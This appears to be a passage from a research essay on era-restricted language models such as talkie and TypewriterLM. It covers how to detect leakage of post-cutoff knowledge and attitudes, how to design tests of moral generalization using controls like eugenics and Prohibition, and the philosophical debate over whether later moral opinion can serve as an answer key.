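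### Measuring surprise

Since no filter is perfect, researchers also test the finished model, for example by measuring the surprisingness of descriptions of later events. To calculate this, they add up −log₂ *p* bits for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, and divide the total by the number of bytes in the text.

Suppose a model splits the sentence "Women may vote." into four tokens (three words and a full stop) and gives them probabilities of 1/64, 1/8, 1/32 and 1/2. These correspond to 6, 3, 5 and 1 bits, or 15 bits in all. The sentence is 15 bytes long, so its surprisingness is 15/15, or 1.0. If the model had given "vote" a probability of 1/2048, that word would have contributed 11 bits, and the surprisingness would be 21/15, or 1.4. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

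Levine and colleagues took their nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. The rise after 1930 is good evidence that talkie's training data contains far less about later decades than about earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence against small leaks, because a few pages about Roosevelt in the training data would hardly change a decade's average.

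Luo and colleagues applied the measure to several models using HISTORY-EVENT, their set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a short opening question followed by an event's description and year, and scored only the description and year.

They also tested recall by asking each model whether it knew about an event and when it took place. For this test, they dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and events that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, could not date and explain, which left 1,744 events. Gemini then judged the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information.

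| Model | Surprisingness before / after cutoff | Recall before cutoff, strict / relaxed | Recall after cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1.14 / 1.61 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, conversational | 1.32 / 1.87 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1.24 / 1.60 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller post-training set | 1.96 / 2.54 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
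| TypewriterLM, larger post-training set | 1.23 / 1.62 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 1.54 / 2.19 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.67 / 2.25 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.65 / 1.96 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Every era-restricted model found events after its cutoff more surprising than earlier ones, by between 19% and 42%. Luo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model made by Meta, and its surprisingness stayed fairly flat across the decades. (It also rose by 42% after its own cutoff of 2023, but only 38 events fall after that date, so this figure means little.)

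The size of the rise is not a reliable way to rank the models by leakage. TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest rise, but it is a weak model that predicted even the earlier events poorly. Its recall score of zero after the cutoff is no more informative, because by the strict standard it also scored zero on the earlier events.

The recall results are more useful for talkie, which can recall many events from the period its training data is meant to cover. By the relaxed standard, its conversational version showed some recall of about nine of the 1,025 events after 1930. This rate is low, but the test probably misses some leaks. Talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run, but in the run that Luo and colleagues report, it got no later event right by the strict standard. Asking each question many times would give a better estimate. The base model's low score is also weak evidence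 against leakage. Post-training raised talkie's strict recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, most likely because a base model isn't trained to answer questions, so the base model may also contain more information about later events than its answers show.

Wrong answers about later events can suggest that later knowledge has not leaked in. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. When asked when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

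### How small a leak can these tests find?

Liu's work on Lüshi-1840 gives the best idea of how sensitive such tests are. Liu measured how poorly the model predicted the text of a Qing dynasty history, which scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927 and which narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Some years are harder to predict than others, so Liu divided each result by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the ratio differed by about 1% or less between the two periods.

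The rise was gradual and began before 1840. Liu attributes this to the court chronicles, which supply most of the collection's later material and end in 1820. The measure depends on how much text about a given year a model was trained on, and that coverage may not match the cutoff in the model's name.

Liu then introduced a leak on purpose, using two smaller models. One was trained on the same text as Lüshi-1840, and the other on that text plus later court records and some later books, which added 2.7%. The rise was 33% in the first model and 16% in the second. The two models scored almost the same on events up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s on, where the added records began. So the measure can detect a leak of this size. But the four late books that Liu found in the real collection make up only 0.05% of it, about a fiftieth of the deliberate leak, and Liu concludes that none of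 the tests would have revealed them.

A test can also miss a leak if it covers facts that the leaked text rarely contains. Educated people in imperial China had a second, formal name called a courtesy name, and Liu asked the models to pick the right one out of four. Lüshi-1840 got 82% right for people who died before 1800 and 35% for those born in 1840 or later, while Qwen2.5-7B got 73% and 66%. The test didn't detect the added court records, even though Lüshi-1840's larger drop looks like a clear sign of the cutoff. For people born after 1840, the model with those records scored 34%, the same as the model without them, because court records seldom give courtesy names.

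Kocur tested 14 words and phrases from the period and 14 from after 1918, each in a sentence written in period style. The largest Polish model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on the period terms and 3.95 on the later ones, while Bielik, a modern Polish model, averaged 1.39 and 1.26. A model that was just worse than Bielik would have predicted both sets worse, so the difference seems to come from the cutoff. Kocur also tried 14 later words that the filter had not searched for, including the Polish for penicillin, radar and supermarket, and the result was nearly the same.

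In this test, a new idea expressed in old words may not surprise the model much. The Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was ordinary in 1900, while "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17. This matters for moral questions because new moral ideas are often expressed in old words. For example, "Women are the equals of men" contains no word that would have puzzled a reader in 1800.

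### When the leak is an attitude

These tests all look for leaked facts or words, but a moral attitude can leak without either. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM may have absorbed post-1913 social values that their tests don't capture. They say such values are hard to detect because researchers have to draw out specific answers and then judge them.

A leaked value is also harder to recognize. If a model with a 1930 cutoff outputs that Roosevelt was president in 1936, its training data almost certainly included something written later. If it outputs that racial segregation is wrong, that judgment may come from a modern source, but it may also come from a book from 1920, or the model may have derived it from principles that the period accepted. The Civil Rights Act leak in TypewriterLM included both a fact and an attitude, since the output stated that the Act "expanded freedom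 of choice". Without the Act's name and date, nobody could have told from the wording that the approval came from after 1913.

Research on AI benchmarks suggests that word filters will help little. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a modern model's training data for programming problems that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. They then tried the standard filters developers use to keep test problems out of training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. In a separate experiment on reasoning puzzles, they fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded test questions. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions from the same test that had no reworded version in the data. The effect may not be as large for moral attitudes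 scattered through pretraining data, but the filters would still miss content that is worded differently.

Post-training is the most worrying route for leakage into talkie. If Claude Sonnet's ratings could train the earlier version to write in lists, they could also train talkie to give more tolerant or even-handed answers. The conversations with Claude Opus could have a similar effect. Neither would necessarily add any facts from after 1930, so HISTORY-EVENT could miss the change.

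A researcher could test for such values by comparing the same model before and after post-training. Yakura and colleagues adapted a 1936 poll question into an unfinished sentence about a married woman who takes a paying job although her husband can support the household. The researcher could measure talkie's surprisal, in bits, for the endings "right" and "wrong", where a lower number means the model finds the ending more likely. Suppose the base model gives 5 bits for "right" and 3 for "wrong", and the conversational version gives 2 and 4. The base model would then favour "wrong" by 2 bits and the conversational version "right" by 2 bits, a shift of 4 bits towards the modern view. Both versions share the same pretraining, so post-training must have caused the shift.

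Such a shift wouldn't prove that Claude's values had leaked, because learning to converse might make any model more agreeable, and the etiquette manuals might also have an effect. To separate these causes, researchers would need a version of talkie that had completed only the first stage of post-training, which uses the period reference books. If the shift appeared only after the stages involving Claude, leakage would be the likely explanation. Levine and colleagues have released only the finished conversational model, so they would have to run this comparison themselves or release the intermediate version.

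This kind of comparison cannot detect attitudes that entered during pretraining, because the base model would already have them. To study those, researchers could copy Liu's method and deliberately contaminate a small model. They might take modern writing about the treatment of women, remove every later name, date and expression, and add it to the training text in increasing amounts. This would show how much modern text it takes to change the model's stance and whether a proposed probe detects the contamination. The experiment should be affordable with small models, although larger ones might respond differently.

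One could also look for attitudes that, like talkie's listicles, are common now but have little to do with moral insight. For example, modern chatbots often tell people to consult a professional or say that there are many valid perspectives. If talkie did this far more often than its period sources, its more impressive moral answers would also deserve suspicion. However, a model without these habits could still have absorbed other modern attitudes.

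Somebody also has to decide which answers count as modern, and using AI for this can reintroduce the same problem. Kocur had five modern language models apply the same written definition of prejudice to 301 passages from the Polish model, and the share they labeled prejudiced varied by a factor of 6.3. Kocur relied on hand reading instead, but read only 32 of the 320 passages in the final set and judged 3 of them prejudiced, which is too few for a precise estimate. Measuring the probabilities of fixed sentences requires no judge and also works on base models. For now, a moral stance that appears in talkie's base model is better evidence than one that appears only after Claude has helped train the model.

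## How would one test moral judgment on questions the era had not settled?

Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1913 answers that women should have the vote, and checks have found no later text in its training data. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways. It could be repeating what most people of the period thought, repeating a reformer in its training text, extending a principle from cases the period had settled, or accepting an argument in the researcher's prompt. Only extending a principle counts as moral generalization, though telling a good argument from a bad one would also show some judgment. Most of the work in designing a test is distinguishing between these explanations.

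### Four explanations for one answer

If the model is repeating the majority, its answers should follow the balance of opinion in its training text. A researcher could measure that balance by searching the text for statements on the question and counting how many take each side. If a third of the statements favour votes for women and the model answers yes about a third of the time, the text alone explains the result. Outsiders could try this with TypewriterLM, since Luo and colleagues say they have released both the model and its training text.

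A keyword search would miss too much, because plenty of people argued for women's votes without using the word "suffrage". Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning when they looked for reworded test problems. They used a program that converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then judged whether the passages closest to each test problem matched it. Converting 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end chips, and TypewriterLM's collection is probably of a similar size. The judge accepted at most 5.5% of the false matches but missed up to 30% of the looser true ones, and the researchers kept finding more matches as they checked more candidates. A search like this can therefore find arguments people made before the cutoff, but finding none doesn't prove that nobody made them.

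For women's suffrage, the search would find reformers such as John Stuart Mill, who published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. To learn whether the model is repeating them, the researcher would retrain it without their writings. Removing Mill's book wouldn't be enough, because reviewers summarized it and opponents quoted it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a similar experiment for mathematics, which removes a result together with its "forget-closure" (the steps that support it, its paraphrases and whatever follows from it) and then tests whether the model can derive the result again. In the moral version, the researcher would also train a comparison model with the same amount of unrelated text removed, because training on less text may itself change a model's answers. If both models favour votes for women equally often, copying the reformers is an unlikely explanation.

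Deciding what to remove from the training data is harder in ethics than in mathematics, where a mathematician can list the axioms that the model may keep. Mill argued for women's votes partly from the principle that birth should not fix a person's place in life, which is the kind of principle the model is supposed to extend. If the researcher removes too little, the model can copy Mill, but if every statement of the principle is removed, the model has nothing to extend. The researcher could train several models, removing first only the explicit calls for women's votes, then also the wider arguments for women's equality, and then also the general arguments against privileges of birth. Comparing the models would show at which stage they stop favouring the vote.

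If a model is too large to retrain, a researcher might try unlearning, which is further training that makes the model stop producing particular knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried this with 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained three modern models to stop disclosing each algorithm, then set programming problems that required it. There were 9 algorithms that none of the models recovered without hints, although two of the three could solve almost all the problems before unlearning. The algorithms they recovered were mostly the simpler ones.

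Zhao and colleagues also found that blocking a model from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, cut its success rate by 19% to 39%. The models seem to have relied on familiar labels to recall what they had memorized. A moral test could check for the same reliance by asking about "women's suffrage" and also, without that phrase, about a widow who owns a shop, pays taxes on it and wants a say in how the town spends them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may survive unlearning, so retraining from scratch is cleaner where it is affordable.

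Testing whether a model can extend a principle requires cases that nobody could have discussed before its cutoff. For example, a 1913 model could be told about a machine that listens to a man for an hour and can then speak any sentence in his voice, and asked whether a newspaper may use it to sell recordings of a speech he never gave. Text from 1913 covers forged letters and libel at length but should contain nothing about such a machine. Women's suffrage would not work as a test because even the argument from taxation was familiar by then. Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures* lists a 1910 Oregon measure called "Suffrage for Women Taxpayers", which voters rejected.

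Researchers also need to check that a case is new. Writers of the early twentieth century could have discussed the ethics of even a case that seems modern, such as heart transplants, since the surgeon Alexis Carrel won a Nobel Prize in 1912 partly for work on transplanting organs. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a case, such as an island where people born in winter may not own land, and asking whether the rule is just. This case would be new but easy, so a correct answer would show little.

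A hypothetical case about an island's land laws becomes more useful in several versions that differ only in who is excluded. One version bars people born in winter from owning land, another bars women, and a third bars people with darker skin. A model that condemns the rule for the winter-born but defends it for women has learned a principle of fairness and failed to extend it to a group that many of its sources treated as inferior. This comparison needs no later opinion poll, but it requires careful interpretation because the versions involving women and race are close to real disputes of the period, and the model might be copying one side of them.

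The remaining explanation is that the model accepted an argument in the prompt. Help in the prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. In the algorithm experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a step-by-step explanation of the missing algorithm, and the average success rate rose from 30% to 73% for one model and from 7% to 47% for another. The improvement shows a real ability to follow an explanation, which is different from the ability to find the solution.

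The model may also agree with any moral argument that sounds confident. A researcher can test for this by comparing a sound argument with a sham one. A sound argument for women's suffrage might be that whoever pays a tax ought to have a voice in how it is spent, that many women pay taxes, and that these women therefore ought to have a voice in how those taxes are spent. The sham version would keep the first premise and the conclusion but replace the second premise with the claim that many women keep careful household accounts. If the sham argument increases support for the vote as much as the sound one does, the model is responding to the conclusion or the tone. The researcher should also include sound and sham arguments against the vote, in case the model is simply more receptive to arguments in favour.

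Both versions have to use terms that existed in the period. An argument about "gender discrimination" might fail because the phrase is absent from a 1913 model's training data, or might succeed because the wording pushes the model towards a modern answer.

### Choosing the questions

A test with only questions like women's suffrage would be easy to misread, so researchers would need four classes of question, sorted by what happened to opinion before and after the cutoff.

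| Class of question | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open then, settled later | Whether women should vote, for a 1913 model | Whether the model's stance is ahead of its era |
| Settled then, reversed later | Whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her | Whether the model can depart from a strong consensus |
| Settled throughout | Whether it is wrong to rob a blind beggar | Whether the model understands the question and can express a stance |
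| Reforms later abandoned | Prohibition and compulsory sterilization | Whether the model is just favouring whatever reform was gaining ground |

In practice, one would first test the model on moral questions that were settled throughout the era. If it condemns robbing a blind beggar only 60% of the time, its 60% support for women's right to vote is probably noise.

Questions on which opinion later reversed are the hardest to pass. According to YouGov, a 1936 Gallup poll found that only 18% of Americans approved of a married woman working in business or industry if her husband could support her, while 88% approve now. A model that sided with the 18% would be more interesting than one that took the later side in an evenly balanced dispute, but the result would not be conclusive, since the 18% presumably included people who wrote books and articles. Yakura and colleagues, who put this and eleven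 other questions to talkie, note that no earlier polls exist on any of their topics. They recommend reporting how long after a model's cutoff such evidence was collected. For the 1936 poll, the gap is about five years for talkie and more than twenty for TypewriterLM.

The questions should also ask for moral judgments, not facts or forecasts. Yakura and colleagues rejected a survey question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical research rather than morality. A question about whether women's votes would lead to better laws has a similar problem, since it asks for a forecast.

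How researchers pick the questions can bias the result. For part of their list, Yakura and colleagues chose the survey questions on which opinion had changed most. That suited their purpose, but in a test of moral judgment it could favour any model that tends to endorse change, if most of the large shifts went in the same direction. Researchers would do better to choose the questions by a fixed rule and publish the list and scoring method before running the model.

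The test also needs a fair number of questions, because a model that picked sides at random would take the later side on at least 8 out of 10 about 5% of the time. Ten questions about women would provide much less evidence than ten about different subjects, since a model that favours votes for women will probably also favour women's paid work and women in political office.

### Why eugenics and Prohibition are needed

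A newspaper reader in 1913 could have noticed that support for women's suffrage was growing and correctly guessed that it would win, without making any moral judgment. A model might also reach the right answer without moral judgment. Its training text describes many reforms that eventually succeeded, so it could learn to favor reform in general. It would then appear to have good moral judgment on women's suffrage and on every other question where the reformers of the day won permanently.

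Eugenics and Prohibition show whether this is happening. Eugenics was the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, other states followed, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. Forced sterilization was later seen as a grave wrong. Prohibition banned making and selling alcohol across the United States from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Both causes drew support from self-described progressives, some of whom also campaigned for women's votes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, for example, worked for both suffrage and Prohibition.

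Votes at the time gave little indication of which reform would last. Arizona's voters approved women's suffrage with 68% of the vote in 1912 and a ban on alcohol with 53% in 1914, according to Ballotpedia's *1914 ballot measures*. Oregon's voters approved suffrage with 52% in 1912. In 1916, 51% of them voted to strengthen the state's ban on alcohol by forbidding liquor imports, and 62% voted against allowing even weak beer, according to the Oregon Secretary of State. A model that followed the trend of these years would have endorsed both reforms.

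Some evidence suggests that language models follow trends in this way. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four modern models to estimate how people in 40 countries would have answered questions about religion, authority, tolerance and similar matters in particular years. They compared the estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models got the direction of change roughly right for between 83% and 92% of the countries. But nearly all the countries had moved towards more secular and individualistic values, so a model could do well by predicting that change everywhere. Six countries had clearly reversed course, and the four models reproduced those reversals in only 4 of 24 cases.

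Daryani and colleagues also compared each model's estimated changes with the surveys in the correct order and then in shuffled order. If a model had captured when a country's opinion changed, shuffling should have made the match worse. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this check in every version of the analysis. The result doesn't transfer directly to moral judgment, because the models were estimating other people's opinions. But their training data probably included a good deal about the reversals, which an era-restricted model's training data would not.

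A moral test could use a simple measure to detect trend-following. For each reform, let *m* be the share of the model's answers that support it and *b* the share of people who supported it at the time. The model's lead on that reform is *m* − *b*. The researcher would then calculate

discrimination = average lead on reforms that lasted − average lead on reforms later abandoned.

Imagine a model that leads its era by 0.17 on votes for women and by 0.20 on compulsory sterilization. Its discrimination is −0.03, so it favours reform in general and has no special insight about women's votes. Another model might have the same lead on votes for women but fall 0.15 below its era's support for sterilization. Its discrimination would be 0.32, which would be much better evidence of judgment. (All these figures are made up.)

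Eugenics is a better control than Prohibition. In 1913 some people already objected that the state had no right to operate on someone against their will. The case against Prohibition depended more on what happened afterwards, including smuggling, organized crime and lost tax revenue, so a 1913 model that supported it might have judged the moral question reasonably but been wrong about the consequences. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about the principle, such as whether the state may forbid a man to drink quietly in his own home.

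Two controls are also very few. Another candidate would be the policy of sending Native American children to boarding schools to make them give up their cultures. Many reformers of the period considered this policy humane.

### A worked example: votes for women in 1913

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, is ahead of its era on women's suffrage. The researcher would first estimate the era baseline. There were no opinion polls, but many American states held referendums on suffrage, in which nearly all the voters were men. These results suit the model reasonably well because, according to Luo and colleagues, most of its training text comes from a collection weighted towards US publications.

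Ballotpedia lists 23 state referendums on women's suffrage between 1910 and 1915, with support ranging from 35% in Massachusetts to 68% in Arizona. Together they drew about 3.36 million votes in favour and 4.45 million against, or 43.0% in favour, so *b* = 0.43. Nearly half of the referendums took place after the model's cutoff, but including them doesn't cause leakage because the researcher uses the results only for scoring. Leaving them out would exclude New York, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which all voted in 1915. Counting only the referendums from 1910 to 1913 gives 45.0% in favour.

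The next quantity is later opinion, *t*. In YouGov's *Voting Rights* (2025), 95% of US adult citizens said women should be allowed to vote in national elections, 3% said they should not, and 2% were not sure. Excluding the unsure, as a referendum does, gives *t* = 0.97. This treats today's opinion as the target, which is open to dispute.

The model's stance *m* is the share of its answers in favour. Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question from talkie, so suppose the researcher does the same and 15 of TypewriterLM's answers favour the vote. These answers, and the score that follows from them, are invented for illustration. They give *m* = 15/25 = 0.60, and

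score = (*m* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*) = (0.60 − 0.43) / (0.97 − 0.43) = 0.31.

A score of 0 means the model's answers split in the same proportion as the voters of its time, and a score of 1 means they match opinion today. The model scores about 0.3.

But 25 answers are too few to make that figure reliable. The standard error of *m* is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 25), or about 0.10, which gives a 95% interval for *m* of about 0.41 to 0.79. The interval for the score is therefore about −0.04 to 0.67, which includes 0, so the answers do not show that the model is ahead of its era. With 100 answers, 60 of them in favour, the interval for the score would narrow to 0.14 to 0.49.

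More answers would not remove the uncertainty about the baseline. With the 1910–1913 figure of 0.45, the score would be 0.29. The age of the text makes a larger difference, since most of TypewriterLM's training text dates from the nineteenth century. In the nine state votes on suffrage alone from 1867 to 1890, support never exceeded 34%. If 0.30 is a better estimate of opinion in the training text, the same 15 answers give a score of 0.45, and the same model would appear further ahead of its sources. The referendums also leave out most women, and women wrote some of the text.

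A more basic difficulty is that repeated answers from one model are not a sample of people. Daryani and colleagues make this point about modern models, so they asked each one to estimate the spread of opinion in a country instead of sampling single answers. *Chronologic* (2026), which studies how well models represent the past, adds that a model may smooth over the differences between the people whose writing it was trained on. A committed suffragist asked the question 25 times would answer yes every time, but a model that answers yes 15 times might be switching between the voices of different writers or might have no firm stance.

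A model that reproduced the range of opinion in 1913 would say yes 43% of the time and score 0, while one that always gave the majority view would say no every time and score −0.80, even though both would only be repeating the views of their era. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models questioned in the same way than for measuring how far any one of them has progressed. The wording of the prompt could also shift *m*, and the interval doesn't account for that shift.

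The formula doesn't suit questions on matters settled throughout, because *t* and *b* are almost equal and the calculation divides by something close to zero. If *b* were 0.97 and *t* 0.98, one extra answer out of 25 would change the score by 4. Researchers should report the share of correct answers for these questions instead. For reforms later abandoned, *t* is lower than *b*, so a model that endorses the reform more often than its contemporaries did correctly gets a negative score.

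### The modern twin and staggered cutoffs

A low score on women's suffrage might mean that the model's values are those of its period, or that a model of that size cannot answer a question about voting consistently. A modern twin helps to separate these possibilities because its training text contains the later view. If the twin, asked in the same way, favoured votes for women only 80% of the time, 0.80 might be a more realistic ceiling than 0.97 for any model of this kind. With that ceiling, the invented stance of 0.60 would score 0.46 instead of 0.31.

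The twin can also help interpret responses to the sham arguments. If it accepts them as readily as the era-restricted model does, both models are probably too weak to follow an argument, and the researcher has learned nothing about the values of the past.

This comparison is not yet possible for women's suffrage, because TypewriterLM has no twin. Talkie has one, but it is an imperfect match. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and that removing questions a person in 1930 could not have been expected to answer only halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from errors in the scanned text and from old print covering different subjects than the web. A difference in moral stance could have the same causes. Yakura and colleagues conclude that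 no available model differs from an era-restricted one only in its cutoff.

A better test would use a set of models with staggered cutoffs. Researchers would collect the same kinds of print for the whole period, process them in the same way, and train models of equal size with cutoffs in, say, 1880, 1890, 1900, 1913 and 1930. They would then ask each model the same questions and compare its stance with the baseline for its own date. If the models' support for women's suffrage only rises in step with the referendums, they are following opinion. If each model is ahead of the voters of its time by a similar amount, that is some evidence of judgment, or at least of a consistent difference between writers and voters. A sudden jump in support after a batch of suffragist newspapers is added to the training data would suggest that the models are copying those newspapers.

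Prohibition would be an especially informative test because support for it rose and then collapsed. Three of the Ranke-4B models, if released, will have suitable cutoffs: 1913, before the national ban; 1929, during it; and 1933, the year of its repeal. If the 1913 and 1929 models favour the ban and only the 1933 model opposes it, their judgments are following events. It would be more impressive if the 1913 model already objected to the ban on principle while supporting votes for women.

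Training every model from scratch would be expensive. Evans suggests training a single model on text in date order and making a copy at each cutoff. One copy is then trained further on the text it has already seen, while the other continues with the next period. Evans expects the resulting models to be slightly worse because the text changes character as training goes on. This method might have an advantage for a moral test, since the most recent text would come last and could influence the answers more.

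A cutoff sets only the latest date of the text, so much older text can still influence a model's answers. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, asked who was president of the United States, could name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, but also gave the answer James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. A model whose answer about the president is seventy years out of date may give equally dated answers about the rights of women. If every model in a set were trained on everything from 1800 up to its cutoff, models with neighbouring cutoffs would share nearly all their text, and their stances might hardly differ. The article suggests training on narrower slices of time instead. A model trained only on text from 1900 to 1913 should be closer to the opinions of 1913, but it would have far less text to learn from and might be too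 weak to answer even the questions that were settled throughout.

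## Do later moral views count as the right answers?

In the worked example on women's suffrage, a 1913 model scored higher the closer it came to present-day American opinion. Hardly anyone will object to this for women's suffrage, but a researcher using the same method in the 1920s might have given a model a lower score for opposing compulsory sterilization. Treating later opinion as correct therefore needs a defence, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a good one.

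### The case that people discover moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If people gradually discover these truths, later opinion is a reasonable but imperfect answer key. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Michael Huemer, 2016) argues that people have done so, citing a long historical shift toward liberalism, a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Over the past few centuries, every country made slavery illegal, democracy spread from no countries in 1800 to about half of them, and women gained the vote. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

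Huemer thinks these changes are too orderly to be chance, since they fit a single outlook, ran in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain changes like the end of legal segregation in the United States in the 1960s. Even if industry made slavery unprofitable, the decline of torture and the spread of women's suffrage would need separate explanations, and it would be a coincidence that all these changes went in the same direction. Huemer instead proposes that liberal values are correct and that people have some limited ability to see this. Societies with very different creation stories came to agree about the age of the Earth in a similar way.

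The details of this account matter for scoring a model. Huemer says that culture influences people so strongly that hardly anyone reaches a view far from their neighbours'. But some people, in his account, are slightly less biased than others. They notice an error that takes only a small change of view to see, and they persuade the rest. The next generation of reformers then starts from the corrected view. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists, because he thought oaths and promises could not bind them.

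If Huemer is right, a 1913 model with excellent moral judgment should be somewhat ahead of 1913, not level with the present. Where opinion later moved a long way, a score of 0.2 might be as much as a Locke could manage, and a score of 1 would be a reason to look again for leakage. (Huemer is describing human beings, though, and a model that has read far more than any person might not have the same limits.)

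*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues instead that the shift is better explained by antirealism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people think. Agreement between societies is also much weaker evidence for a moral view if they took it from one another, willingly or not, than if each reached it independently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that abolition was not inevitable. Many civilizations had people who questioned slavery, but only one lasting movement against it ever arose, in eighteenth-century Britain, and its view eventually spread to the rest of the world.

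### Progress without deciding whether moral truths exist

One can believe in moral progress without being a moral realist. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell refuse to measure progress against any fixed list of correct norms. Earlier generations made serious moral mistakes because of biases we still have, so any list we wrote now would probably contain mistakes too. Buchanan and Powell put more weight on how people form moral judgments, and trust a judgment more if the people making it had good information about a norm's consequences, considered the alternatives, heard from those usually left out and took precautions against predictable biases.

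They are particularly concerned about inequality as a source of bias. They cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She comes across as a thoughtful, affectionate grandmother, but her neighbours' suffering made no impression on her. After a tax protest in the village attached to the family's estate, the authorities had broken its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She mentions this in passing and calls it a fine example.

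This approach gives a researcher a reason to prefer today's opinion on women's suffrage beyond the fact that people hold it today. In 1913 nearly all voters and legislators were men, while women now take part in the argument on much more equal terms. But Buchanan and Powell count a fair degree of equality among the good conditions, and somebody who rejected equality in 1913 would reject that condition too. Buchanan and Powell accept something close to this objection, since they think people can best judge whether human rights are an improvement where society already respects those rights to some extent. Their view is circular, but not obviously in a bad way, since nobody can find out whether women make good physicists in a country that keeps them out of laboratories.

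The approach also implies that a later opinion isn't automatically better. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only where life is fairly safe. It can wear away if people face harsh conditions or merely come to believe that they do. (*Butchering Benevolence* objects that concern for outsiders is then unrealistic exactly where it matters most.) European opinion of foreigners in 1938, after years of economic depression and with war approaching, would therefore be a poor answer key for a 1913 model. Researchers should choose the target date based on the conditions at the time, not just use the most recent poll.

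### The case that each age approves of itself

A sceptic can be sure that slavery is wrong and still argue that people would see history as leading up to their own values whether or not values had improved. If values change without any overall direction, as in Schwitzgebel's Random Walk Theory, the score only measures how closely a model's values match ours.

According to The New Republic's *No Easy Answers*, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the history of science can be told as a series of arguments that one side won. He thought the change from the old European order to modern society was different, because the defenders of the old order died out without being refuted. If the same is true of the opponents of women's suffrage, later opinion mostly reflects which side outlived the other. A project such as *ProgressGym*, which aims to learn the mechanisms of moral progress, would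 then learn only how some opinions replace others.

It is hard to deny that there was a direction, because some of Huemer's evidence consists of counts, such as the number of countries that permit slavery, which don't depend on what anyone thinks of slavery. The sceptic's stronger position is to accept the direction but deny that it is an improvement.

*Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* looks for a position between the two sides. Wilson is unhappy with the realist idea that the wrongness of slavery is a timeless truth, and asks whether it was already true at the big bang. But Wilson also rejects the view that a change in morals is like a change in clothes, and argues that people can learn morally, much as a beginner learns the piano. On this account, calling new beliefs and practices better means that adopting them was learning and that going back would be a loss. If ancient slavery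 was not wrong, then people have learned nothing about slavery since, which Wilson finds plainly false. A determined sceptic will reply that whether people have learned anything is what is in dispute.

Wilson's position is still useful for choosing test questions because it implies that not every change in moral opinion is learning. In traditional Asian societies families care for their elderly relatives, while in England many old people live in care homes, and Wilson doubts that humanity could learn that one arrangement is better. Opinion on such a question might change greatly without producing a right answer, so the question does not belong in a scored test.

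### Abolition and the limits of reasoning

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning, and not mere change, without assuming that our present beliefs are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can examine the process that produced the change. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes, reducing bias and "experiments in living", in which people try a new arrangement and find out whether they can live with it.

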